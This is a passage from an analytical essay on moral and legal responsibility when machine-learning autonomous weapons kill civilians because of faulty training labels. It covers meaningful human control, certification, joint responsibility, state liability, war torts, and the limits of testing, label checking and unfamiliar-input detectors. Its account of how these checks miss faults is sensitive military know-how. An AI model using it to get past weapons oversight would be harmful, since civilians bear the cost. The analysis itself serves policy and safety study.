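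Defenders of this view can give a better reply if the commander plans for the worst case. Before the launch, he could ask whether the attack would still be justified if the recogniser were wrong about every civilian object within reach. If he honestly concludes that it would, he cannot later claim that the false error rate misled him, because his decision did not depend on it. But if he would launch only because he believes the error rate is 2 per cent, he needs good reasons to trust that figure, and limits alone cannot give him those reasons.

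A commander who plans for the worst case is responsible for accepting the risk but does not necessarily deserve blame. If stopping the warships was important enough to justify endangering the 2 civilian ships, and he had no safer way to do it, he owes an explanation but may have done nothing wrong. If he could easily have waited until the civilian ships had left, he deserves blame for taking the risk, and would deserve it even if the weapons had hit only warships.

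The commander in the water-truck case had limited the worst case to one strike, but he was relying on that morning's traffic reports for a two-hour attack. A new report in the second hour might have shown him that water trucks had begun to use the road, but he could have stopped the attack only if he could still recall the munition. If he couldn't, he would have needed to set a shorter window and check the traffic again before launching another munition. If he could have done this without losing much chance of stopping the army trucks, it is reasonable to blame him for choosing the longer window.

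## The view that control and responsibility are shared from data collection to launch

A shorter window would have made it less likely that the munition met a civilian truck, but it would not have corrected a wrong label. Before a commander receives a weapon, other people have chosen its training pictures, labelled them, tested the software and approved it for use, and someone may have updated it since. Any of them can introduce a data fault or miss one, and the commander usually cannot see or undo what they did. Some philosophers and engineers therefore think that everyone who shapes what the weapon does, not only the commander, shares the control and the responsibility.

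### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing as the two conditions for meaningful human control. They adapted them from a philosophical theory of free will and moral responsibility. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues restated the conditions for engineers. The group worked at Delft University of Technology and included van den Hoven.

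Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The "system" includes the people and organisations around the machine. The Delft group compares this with a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity changes. The equivalent test for a weapon is whether its behaviour would change if the reason for attacking disappeared, and stay the same if only something irrelevant changed.

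Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands both what it can do and the moral significance of using it. A supervisor of an automated car who did not know the traffic rules would not qualify.

Suppose first that the labellers took canvas covers as a sign of army trucks. Tracking fails because the munition responds to canvas instead of the commander's reasons for attacking. It would still attack a canvas-covered truck that the army had sold to a baker, although the commander would no longer have a reason to attack it. It might also let an army truck pass if soldiers had taken the cover off, even though the commander's reason would remain. Tracing probably fails as well. The labellers knew how they had recognised army trucks but may not have known that their labels were for a weapon, while the engineers knew about the weapon but believed the false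 test results.

If the recogniser has learned to associate dirt roads with military trucks, tracking can seem to succeed. As long as army trucks keep to dirt and civilian trucks to tarmac, the munition attacks the right trucks. The fault appears only when someone tests the recogniser on trucks that break this pattern, for example civilian trucks on dirt. If an engineer runs this test, sees the result and still approves the weapon for a farming district, any resulting harm is traceable to her. If nobody runs the test, tracing fails, even though someone could easily have gained the understanding it requires.

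When the village well fails and water trucks start to use the road, the commander's reason for thinking the road safe no longer holds. The recogniser works as well as before, but the munition cannot respond to this change. The wider system could respond if somebody watched the traffic and could recall the munition. Without a recall, tracking fails for the rest of the two hours. Tracing can still succeed if the commander understood the weapon's error rate and knew that traffic can change.

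The two conditions help to show when an army lacks control, but they do not establish that anyone is to blame. If nobody understood the labels, the conditions imply that the munition was not under meaningful human control, but the labellers and engineers may have done nothing wrong. Defenders of the theory can reply that its main use is to prevent such cases, because designers can apply the conditions before anyone is hurt.

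### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from the two conditions. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to weapons.

Engineers already specify the weather and roads in which a system can work. The Delft group says a system should also have an explicit "moral operational design domain", the situations in which it ought to work. For the munition, the technical domain might be dry roads in daylight, and the moral domain would exclude roads that civilians use. Software can keep an aircraft inside a set area, but the group concedes that moral limits are much harder to enforce and will stay blurred. People must therefore be free to decide that a system is unacceptable in some settings.

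People and machines also need compatible representations of the task. In hiring, an employer and an applicant may have different ideas of competence, and a program may use yet another measure of it. With an autonomous weapon, a commander may take "military truck" to mean a truck that the army uses, while the recogniser has learned to apply the label to trucks with canvas covers. Because the label is the same, nobody may notice the difference.

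The third property concerns how much responsibility each person should bear:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be held responsible only for what they have authority over. The commander had authority to launch the munition but could not check its labels, so he should not be held responsible for them. An engineer might be able to find the fault but lack the authority to delay delivery. The group warns against making people scapegoats for a system they could not influence.

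Finally, what the machine does should be explicitly linked to what people decided. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it. The organisation also has to record decisions so that investigators can trace any harm back to the ones that led to it. The group admits that this requirement may be more demanding than tracing as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described it. In the water truck case, the records might lead investigators to a labelling instruction and the person who approved it, but they would still have to establish whether she had been careless.

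### Certification in place of control during the attack

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that human certification of weapons matters more than human control during an attack. She argues that people often decide badly then because they are short of time, stressed and overloaded with unreliable information. She considers deciding beforehand which targets to attack, and under what conditions, the most meaningful form of control.

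Cummings wants certification at two levels. At the strategic level, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate. Mistakes still happen, as when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but she thinks the line of accountability is clear. At the design level, manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them must prove that the weapon identifies targets significantly better than humans would in similar circumstances.

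The Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 Cummings judged that weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not, partly because engineers could not predict when a recogniser would make a mistake. For example, a bus lying on its side, which is rare in everyday driving but typical of a battlefield, can confuse software trained on upright buses. Recognisers may have improved since then, but they would still have to meet the standard.

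Her proposal puts the burden of proof on the people best placed to find data faults. However, wrong labels can corrupt the comparison with humans. If the recogniser has learned the labellers' mistake, it will score higher on those labels than a human expert who identifies every truck correctly. To avoid this, the certifiers would need test vehicles whose owners they knew from other records.

### Different duties for different weapons

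In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, also want duties for designers but would keep human control during the attack. They argue that human control must prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians, leave someone a court could justly hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives.

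How much human control is needed depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They distinguish five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the human does | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | By default |
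| 3 | Approves each target that a program selects | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Supervises and can stop an attack | Only for defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Sets the mission goals before launch | Not acceptable, unless the area and time are so limited that the targeting decisions are still clearly a human's |

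States would have to agree internationally on any exception to the first two levels. At levels 1 to 3 a human decides on every attack, so the weapon is not autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering and learned decision-making as reasons for more control, because both can make a weapon less predictable. The water-truck munition loiters, relies on machine learning and works at level 5, so they would almost certainly forbid it.

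They would not make an exception even for the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box chosen by its operator but cannot loiter. An earlier version that could only find targets this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets with a laser.

Their proposal also creates duties before the attack. Designers must enable operators to understand how the weapon processes data and why it proposes a target, and armies must teach operators about its known and likely limits. These duties and Cummings's certification deal with different faults. An operator who had to approve each target could consider news that the village well had failed, which no one could have known when certifying the weapon months earlier. But a certifier with ownership records would be more likely than the operator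 to find the wrong labels.

### Miller's account of joint responsibility

Seumas Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, uses the example of a drone strike to explain how several people can all be responsible for one death. A soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study video from a drone and confirm the report, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds each person responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The analysts did not fire, but they established what the man was doing, and the operator relied on that.

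Labelling and testing are similar to the analysts' work, since they are supposed to establish what counts as a target. But on Miller's definition, people act jointly only if each intentionally does their part, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end they share. An engineer at an arms company would usually meet this condition, but a freelance labeller who believes she is marking trucks for a traffic survey does not, because she does not share the army's end.

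Miller has a second argument for holding people who work on the weapon before launch responsible. If leaders knew, or should have known, that a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable and used it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. One of his examples is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one. He does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular mistake, so knowing that recognition systems sometimes fail could be enough to make someone responsible.

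This makes it easier to hold people responsible, but Miller distinguishes being responsible from deserving blame. Even where responsibility is shared, he would prohibit autonomous weapons that no human can override after launch. He would allow weapons that a human supervises under some conditions.

### The problem of many hands

Many people can contribute to a harm without any one of them seeming to have done enough, or known enough, to deserve blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can arise without autonomous weapons. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Cummings, one government investigation found 130 human errors that helped cause the accident.

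Labelling can spread the blame across even more people. Suppose 40 people each label 500 pictures of trucks, and each wrongly labels 25 canvas-covered civilian trucks as military. Together they produce 1,000 wrong labels among 20,000 pictures, or 5 per cent. If one of them had made no mistakes, the share would have fallen only to about 4.9 per cent, and the recogniser would almost certainly have learned the same rule. Each labeller could therefore truthfully say that the driver of the water truck would probably have died even without their own mistakes.

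People involved later in the process can plead ignorance of faults in the data. Engineers can say they trusted the labels, testers that they trusted the engineers, and commanders that they trusted the test report. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect such defenses in criminal trials. Manufacturers, programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each point to their limited role, the complexity of the system, or the difficulty of testing for every battlefield. A court might then be unable to establish that any of them had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires.

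One reply is that data faults are often less scattered than they look. Labelling mistakes do the most damage when they follow a pattern, and all 40 labellers are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If they were following a written instruction to treat canvas covers as military, the person who wrote it contributed heavily to the fault and may have known enough to see the danger. But the labellers might instead have shared an assumption that nobody wrote down.

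Miller offers a different reply, which is to change people's jobs. An institution can attach new duties to a role, and anyone who takes the role becomes responsible for them. An army could make one officer responsible for checking the labels against ownership records, so that a failure to check would clearly be that officer's fault. Otherwise, the engineers and testers might each assume that somebody else had checked.

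Miller also suggests that an institution or unit could be criminally liable for a very bad outcome to which many members made very small contributions, even if no single contribution would normally be a crime. Punishment could vary with each person's part, and commanders would usually be punished more severely than their subordinates. Members who only failed to report what others were doing could also be liable.

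These replies work well when somebody neglected a duty. They help less when the officer searches the ownership records carefully and still misses the mistake. She can explain what she did, so the driver's family would have someone to question, but she does not deserve blame. Miller's argument for punishing the unit would not apply either, because it requires the members to be jointly culpable. Sharing responsibility can therefore reduce the number of deaths for which no one is to blame, but it cannot eliminate them.

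### Records, signatures and new tests

People can carry out these duties only if they know where the data came from. SIPRI reports that the experts it consulted want operators to be told what the training data represented, how people labelled them, how developers trained the system and how it performed in tests. The same information would help investigators after a harmful attack. SIPRI also recommends that weapons reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon is lawful, examine whether the data represent the place of intended use. Reviewers could test whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Developers could consult cultural advisers when they choose labels and proxies.

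SIPRI acknowledges some difficulties. Collecting data that represent a local population well may require more surveillance of that population. Developers may not know where an army will use the system. It is also unclear whether people in a fast-moving operation can be expected to look for bias on top of their other tasks.

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) takes a similar approach to military AI in general. The Dutch foreign ministry set up GC REAIM, an international commission with Cummings and van den Hoven among its members and Miller on its advisory group. The commission wants states to guarantee human responsibility from the first idea for a system until its retirement, with legal and ethical evaluation, compliance monitoring and rigorous testing. It also wants engineers to design systems so that ultimate responsibility for critical decisions stays with human operators. This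 is in some tension with sharing responsibility, because an operator who receives a false test report cannot correct it.

SIPRI's measures do not require a named person to sign for the data. Such signatures would be a simple way to create the links that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for. One person could sign for the labelling instructions, another for the test and another for each update, and each would know beforehand that investigators could question them later. But a signature is useful only if the signer has the time and access to check the work and the authority to refuse to sign.

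GC REAIM describes a legal principle that states have duties of due diligence, which change as the risks change. It follows that systems should be tested again after changes. Suppose an army updates its recogniser during a war and keeps the threshold at 0.90. At that threshold, the old version wrongly flagged 20 of 1,000 civilian trucks, and the new one flags 60. If nobody repeats the test, commanders will go on relying on an error rate of 2 per cent when the real rate is 6 per cent. Moving to a new region can have the same effect, even if the software stays the same.

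### Contractors' secrecy

Private companies build much of this software and may treat their training data as a trade secret. SIPRI notes that many military systems now rely on foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies train and others adapt. An army that adapts one may have full records of its own pictures but none of the data the company used to train it. Some technical experts also doubt that anyone can audit a machine learning system well enough, even with full access.

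Secrecy can prevent tracing even when each relevant fact is known to somebody. A contractor's engineer might know that the labels were based on guesses but not where the army will use the weapon. The officer who approves it might know about the villages near the road but not about the labels. Neither has the combined understanding that tracing requires, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from sharing what they know.

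Cummings wrote in 2019 that the United States indemnified weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, and she wanted to end that policy for autonomous weapons in particular. A company that might have to pay for a data fault has more reason to look for one before delivery, but after an accident it might also have more reason to hide what it finds.

Supporters of shared responsibility can answer that the army, as the customer, can insist on access. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system whose training data they could not see, although it is unclear how many other states would refuse. The contractor would not need to publish anything, since inspectors could examine the data in confidence. An official who buys the weapon without such an inspection may not know that the labels are wrong, but he knows that nobody on the army's side has checked them.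 If the weapon later kills a civilian because of those labels, he cannot use the contractor's secrecy as an excuse, because he agreed to it.

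## The view that people or states can answer for harm they could not control

An official can have a contractor's data inspected and still buy a weapon with a fault the inspectors missed. If the weapon then kills the driver of the water truck although everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers and lawyers think responsibility does not always require control. In many legal systems, for example, the owner of a dangerous animal has to pay when it hurts someone, however carefully the owner guarded it. People might similarly accept responsibility for a weapon in advance, or the law might make a state pay for the harm it does.

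### Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gamble

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argued that people can take responsibility for an unpredictable weapon by making a "moral gambit". People who make this gambit accept, before using the weapon, that they will be to blame if it does something nobody wanted or foresaw, and they hope it never will.

Taddeo and Blanchard start from the traditional view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they intended it, caused it, understood its effects and their moral significance, and had a choice. They set choice aside because it raises questions about free will that have nothing to do with AI, and argue that autonomous weapons make the other three conditions hard to meet. The commander in the water-truck case intended to destroy army trucks, and people who intend an action do not necessarily intend everything it causes.

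They hold that responsibility is "meaningful" only if attributing it to a person is justified and fair. It is justified if the person's intentions and decisions are connected to the outcome, and fair if the person had enough information to consider the alternatives. The person must also accept the resulting blame or praise as a judgement of their own character.

Responsibility that comes only with rank does not meet this standard. Other philosophers have suggested that senior officials could, by taking office, accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this holds people responsible because of their position instead of their decisions, and may create scapegoats. They also discuss Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold everyone in a network responsible for the harm it produces, whether or not they were careless. That would encourage everyone to be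 more careful, but it is not meant to assign blame.

The gambit must be voluntary and informed. An army cannot order an officer to make it, and an officer who has no choice about using the weapon cannot make it. Designers and developers can make it if they take part intentionally.

Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They call a weapon lethal if its users aim to kill or permanently injure people. Anyone who launches such a weapon gambles with other people's lives, and being willing to take the blame does not make this acceptable. The rule of distinction protects civilians from such a gamble. Combatants may have given up their right not to be attacked, but Taddeo and Blanchard argue that they did so on the understanding that their enemies would kill them intentionally, not through a weapon's unintended behaviour.

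It is unclear whether the water-truck munition counts as non-lethal. Its commander wanted to destroy trucks, and Taddeo and Blanchard count weapons for destroying equipment as non-lethal. But they also require armies to reduce the risk of unintended deaths as far as possible, and an army that fires explosives at occupied trucks does little to reduce that risk. A weapon that attacks only unmanned drones would more clearly be non-lethal. The gambit is therefore least available for the deaths that make people worry about a responsibility gap. In those cases, Taddeo and Blanchard hold that nobody should have launched the weapon.

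### Whether accepting blame makes someone blameworthy

Suppose a woman promises to take the blame for anything her brother does with her car, and he crashes it. She may owe the other driver an apology and the cost of repairs, but her promise does not mean she drove badly. A commander who accepts responsibility beforehand may likewise become liable, so others can demand an explanation, compensation or his resignation, but whether he deserves blame still depends on what he did.

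Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the commander, unlike the woman, made the dangerous decision himself. This is true, but it means that his acceptance makes little difference. If the gamble was reckless, he deserves blame for it even if he accepted nothing. If it was permissible and he took every precaution, it is hard to see why a bad result should count against his character, since another commander might make the same gamble with the same information and be lucky.

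The gambit is also harder to defend when a commander relied on a false test report, because he did not know how large a risk he was accepting. Its defenders can say that he accepted every outcome, foreseen or not, but he did so without the information that Taddeo and Blanchard themselves think fairness requires.

Accepting responsibility may be more useful before an attack than after it. An officer who knows that she will have to answer for any failure has a good reason to ask who labelled the pictures and how anyone checked them. If no well-informed officer will volunteer, the army has reason to doubt the weapon. However, the choice may not be truly voluntary if refusing may damage an officer's career.

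The volunteer may also take the blame for other people's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. An army could point to the commander's signature and never investigate the labels. Taddeo and Blanchard try to prevent this by asking armies to audit their weapons, keep records of how they were developed and choose software that people can interpret. These measures would help investigators find a careless engineer, but the commander would still have accepted the blame for a fault that nobody could have found.

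### State responsibility and honest mistakes

A state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, what soldiers do in that capacity counts as an act of their state, even if the soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, quotes two treaties on war, the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which both make a warring party that violates their rules liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

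Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (*Israel Law Review*) that autonomous weapons do not make it harder to attribute conduct to a state, because the commander's decision to use the weapon is the state's conduct, whatever the weapon does next. She thinks the difficulty is deciding whether a mistaken attack breaches any obligation.

In her main example, an army base has a defence system that identifies approaching people as threats partly by whether they carry weapons and ignore warnings. Fighters attack a nearby village at night, and the villagers flee towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and do not respond to the warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check. They wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he orders the system to fire. In another, the system fires without human confirmation.

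In the second version, Pacholska finds that the state is responsible because the army failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. In the first, she concludes that if no other precaution was feasible, the state breached no obligation and therefore owes nothing under this body of law. Her conclusions are the same whether the false information came from software or from the sentries, so this gap in responsibility existed before AI.

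Her conclusion depends on a disputed reading of the rule of distinction. Some lawyers think any attack on civilians breaks the rule, even one made by honest mistake. They point out that Additional Protocol I expressly requires intent for the most serious violations, known as grave breaches, but not for the basic rule. Others think that "directing" an attack against civilians requires some kind of intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake would rule out.

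Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the rule as a ban on "intentional attacks", but the case was about arms exports and arguably did not depend on this point. Official documents from Israel, New Zealand and the United States also emphasise what commanders intended or honestly believed. This support makes her reading defensible but does not settle the question.

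If she is right, a state can escape responsibility most easily for the faults that are hardest to find. Suppose the labellers' mistake about canvas covers went undetected despite a careful search, and the commander did everything feasible to verify his target. The state might then have breached no legal obligation by killing the driver. But its defence would be much weaker if a human could feasibly have looked at the camera image before the munition dived.

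The duty to review new weapons might cover some data faults. Pacholska distinguishes a mechanical malfunction, which usually excuses the state, from an overlooked design failure, which can breach the duty of review. Faulty training data are more like a design failure, because the software does what it learned to do. But a state that reviewed the weapon properly and still missed the labeling errors could argue it had met that duty.

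States also have an incentive to describe bad decisions as malfunctions. Pacholska cites a United Nations report on the war in Yemen that criticised the Saudi-led coalition's investigators for frequently attributing civilian losses to "technical error" when the coalition's procedures did not appear to change.

Pacholska also thinks it would be unfair to try a commander in a military court if a complex weapon had passed its review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests. She suggests treating future weapons that could change their own rules of operation as agents of the state, so that the state could be responsible even if the commander did nothing wrong. This might keep the commander out of the moral crumple zone. It would not close the gap for honest mistakes, however, because it only makes the attack the state's conduct, and the weapon has neither the intent nor the carelessness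 that a breach may require.

### War torts and strict liability

A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing a road accident by careless driving, for which the injured person can claim compensation. In *War Torts*, the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues that international law should have an equivalent for war. She defines war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. They would exist alongside war crimes, for which individuals are responsible.

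Crootof proposes that states be strictly liable for harm from autonomous weapons, meaning that they pay even if everyone was careful. A state could reduce its payment only by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Under negligence, the usual alternative, victims bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Crootof also thinks that victims could almost never prove negligence in such complex systems. The state chooses to use these dangerous weapons, has the most influence over their design and can afford to pay.

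Strict liability also gives an army a reason to use a weapon less often. Suppose each launch carries a 2 per cent risk of killing one person in a civilian truck, and the state must pay $500,000 for each death, so the expected cost is $10,000 a launch. A careful army would pay nothing under a negligence rule, however many munitions it launched. Under strict liability, it would have to decide whether each attack was worth the extra $10,000, though that expense might do little to deter a rich army.

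The payments could also expose a data fault, because the claims, unlike the test, would not depend on the faulty labels. If the real error rate were 60 per cent, the expected cost would be $300,000 a launch, and the army would soon have reason to doubt its test report. Somebody independent would have to decide who was a civilian, since an army that trusted its recogniser might record the dead driver as a soldier.

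Under Crootof's 2016 proposal, a war tort requires a violation, so if Pacholska is right that an honest and reasonable mistake violates nothing, strict liability would not apply to it. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) removes this obstacle by proposing that states pay for lawful as well as unlawful acts that harm civilians. The driver's family would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule. But this version would also cover mistakes by human pilots and the incidental deaths that the law now permits, so it would cost states far more and give them more reason to reject it.

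### What victims would receive

Payment without blame may seem to put a price on civilian lives, because an army could budget for the deaths it expected to cause and continue as before. Such payment also does not give victims the satisfaction that Human Rights Watch (2015) expects them to get from seeing a guilty person condemned.

Crootof accepts that money cannot make up for a death, but argues in *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) that it can pay for funerals, medical treatment and rebuilding, and can meet victims' need for acknowledgement and respect. States could still prosecute anyone who had committed a crime. If nobody is guilty, refusing the money would not bring the family a conviction, so the objection applies better to states that pay to avoid an investigation.

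Separating payment from blame might also make states more willing to pay. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew fired despite data that suggested otherwise. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, the navy never publicly punished anyone, and the families received no finding about who was responsible. The settlement shows that a state may pay when it can avoid blame, but it is weak evidence that states would bind themselves in advance to pay.

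At present, injured civilians have few ways to claim compensation. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that "you don't really have liability in war", although the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product. Rules on state immunity generally prevent people from suing a foreign state in their own courts. The civilians' own government can claim on their behalf, but it may have political reasons not to, may give up the claim in a peace treaty, or may spend any money it receives on rebuilding. In 2012 the International Court of Justice found no binding rule that every individual victim must receive full compensation, since almost every peace settlement of the previous century had either waived reparations or used arrangements such as lump-sum payments.

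Criminal courts rarely fill this gap. By late 2022 the International Criminal Court had ordered reparations in three cases, and Crootof notes that only one of the orders required individual compensation. The convicted man could not pay, so the money had to come from a trust fund financed largely by voluntary contributions.

States sometimes set up a special claims body after a particular war, as Ukraine and its supporters have sought to do. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) objects that such bodies help only specific, politically popular groups. She would prefer a permanent institution, which could be a court, a claims commission or both. In her 2016 article, she also suggests independent representatives who could sue states on behalf of victims. The water-truck driver's family could then bring a claim even if their own government had lost interest, but only if the state that launched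 the munition had agreed to let the institution hear such claims.

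## Can testing and monitoring reveal data faults before they cause harm?

Whether anyone deserves blame for the driver's death depends largely on whether somebody could have found the fault beforehand. If an ordinary test would have shown that the munition confused water trucks with army trucks, its engineers cannot use ignorance as an excuse. If no available test would have shown it, they have a good excuse, but the limits the commander set also gave him less control than he believed.

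### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers show a recogniser 300 civilian trucks and it wrongly flags none of them. Its false-positive rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

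The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For the recogniser, 300 clean trials give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 give the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent.

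A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test in which one truck in 300 is wrongly flagged supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.6 per cent. If engineers then correct the software, the new version has no test record, and repeating the one failed trial does not give it a record of 300 trials. Even a very low error rate can matter for a weapon in wide use. If an army's munitions assess 50,000 civilian trucks during a war, a rate of 0.1 per cent means about 50 misidentifications.

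The bound holds only for conditions like those the testers sampled, so trials in dry daylight provide no bound for snow. To support an upper bound of 1 per cent for each combination of five kinds of weather, six kinds of terrain and four viewing angles, testers would need 120 sets of 300 trials, or 36,000 trials in all.

Even a properly random sample can miss a rare type of vehicle. If 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 is a water truck, there is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 300 contains none. The recogniser could therefore misidentify every water truck and still probably make no errors in the test. If it made no other errors, the claim that its overall error rate is below 1 per cent would also be true, because water trucks are only 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles.

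The trials also have to be independent. Thirty pictures of each of ten trucks may provide little more evidence than ten trials, because a recogniser that identifies a truck correctly once will probably do so again. Ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

Finally, the bound limits only how often the recogniser disagrees with the labels. If the labels are wrong, the rate of wrongful attacks could be far higher than the bound.

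### Checking the labels

Software can search for wrong labels. In a common method called confident learning, engineers train a recogniser on part of a collection and run it on the rest. A label is suspect if the recogniser confidently gives a different answer.

Confident learning, a method for finding wrong labels, works well on some small, tidy datasets. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one 96.7 to 99.8 per cent of the time. Its estimates of the number of wrong labels ranged from 70 to 101 per cent of the true figure. On a harder dataset with 100 categories, it estimated that 34.7 per cent of labels were wrong, when the true share was 41.3 per cent.

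Results can be much worse on other data. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers checked 40,000 scanned pages used to test document software and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent. Confident learning estimated the share at between 2 and 6 per cent, depending on the recogniser, and found less than a quarter of the labels that the reviewers had questioned. Labels for weapons often include a box round each object, which allows more kinds of mistake. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that even the best methods for such labels missed up to 66 per cent of the errors.

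None of these figures measures the mistake in the water-truck case. Confident learning finds wrong labels by checking where they differ from the recogniser's predictions, so it will miss these errors if the recogniser has learned the labellers' rule about canvas covers.

An army can find such a mistake by checking labels against evidence from outside the picture. If officials trace the owners of 300 randomly chosen trucks labelled "military" and find no civilians, the 3/n rule supports a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of those labels are wrong. This check is slow but feasible where ownership records exist, though they are rarely available for enemy trucks photographed by satellite.

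### Stress tests in new places and conditions

Testers can hold back a whole region, season or sensor from training, rather than random pictures, to see how well a recogniser performs under conditions absent from its training data. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight large models for satellite images on 11 tasks with real changes of place, time, scale and sensor. The models did about 20 per cent worse on the unfamiliar data, whatever their size, design or training method.

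The loss of accuracy varies greatly. In *WILDS* (2020), software for driving scenes trained on images from New York lost only a little accuracy in California, but the radar recogniser in Shaya's experiment lost 74 percentage points when the scenery changed. In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) say that performance is necessarily lower in real use than in tests. That claim is too strong, since a test can be harder than the real task, but an army cannot assume that its loss will be small.

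Testers who lack images of bad weather can simulate it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) added artificial cloud to satellite and aerial images and tested how well 16 models classified the type of scene. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clear images to 34 per cent under moderately severe cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. The models that were most accurate on clear images were not reliably the most accurate in cloud, so an army that compared products only in good weather could buy one that performs worse in cloud than the alternatives.

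A stress test covers only the changes that somebody thought of and could photograph or simulate, so an army can commission 50 stress tests without including a canvas-covered water truck. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) recommend a safety margin around a system's intended operating conditions, but they call checking those conditions "very challenging and an open research question".

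### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers want a weapon to hold fire when it encounters something unlike its training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to identify such inputs. One kind flags an image as unfamiliar when the image-recognition model has low confidence in its classification. Another compares the model's internal representation of the image, called its features, with the features of the training images.

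Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence-based detectors with 14 models trained on everyday photographs. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. At those rates, if a weapon encountered 1,000 familiar and 10 unfamiliar vehicles, the detector would stop it from firing on 50 of the familiar vehicles and only about 4 of the unfamiliar ones.

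Li and colleagues argue that the flaw is inherent, because a recogniser trained to separate trucks from cars learns only the features that distinguish the two. If a dog shares some of a truck's features, the recogniser may label it a truck with high confidence. In one of their demonstrations, a recogniser trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced similar features for dogs and cats, and a feature-based detector was barely better than chance at identifying the dogs as new.

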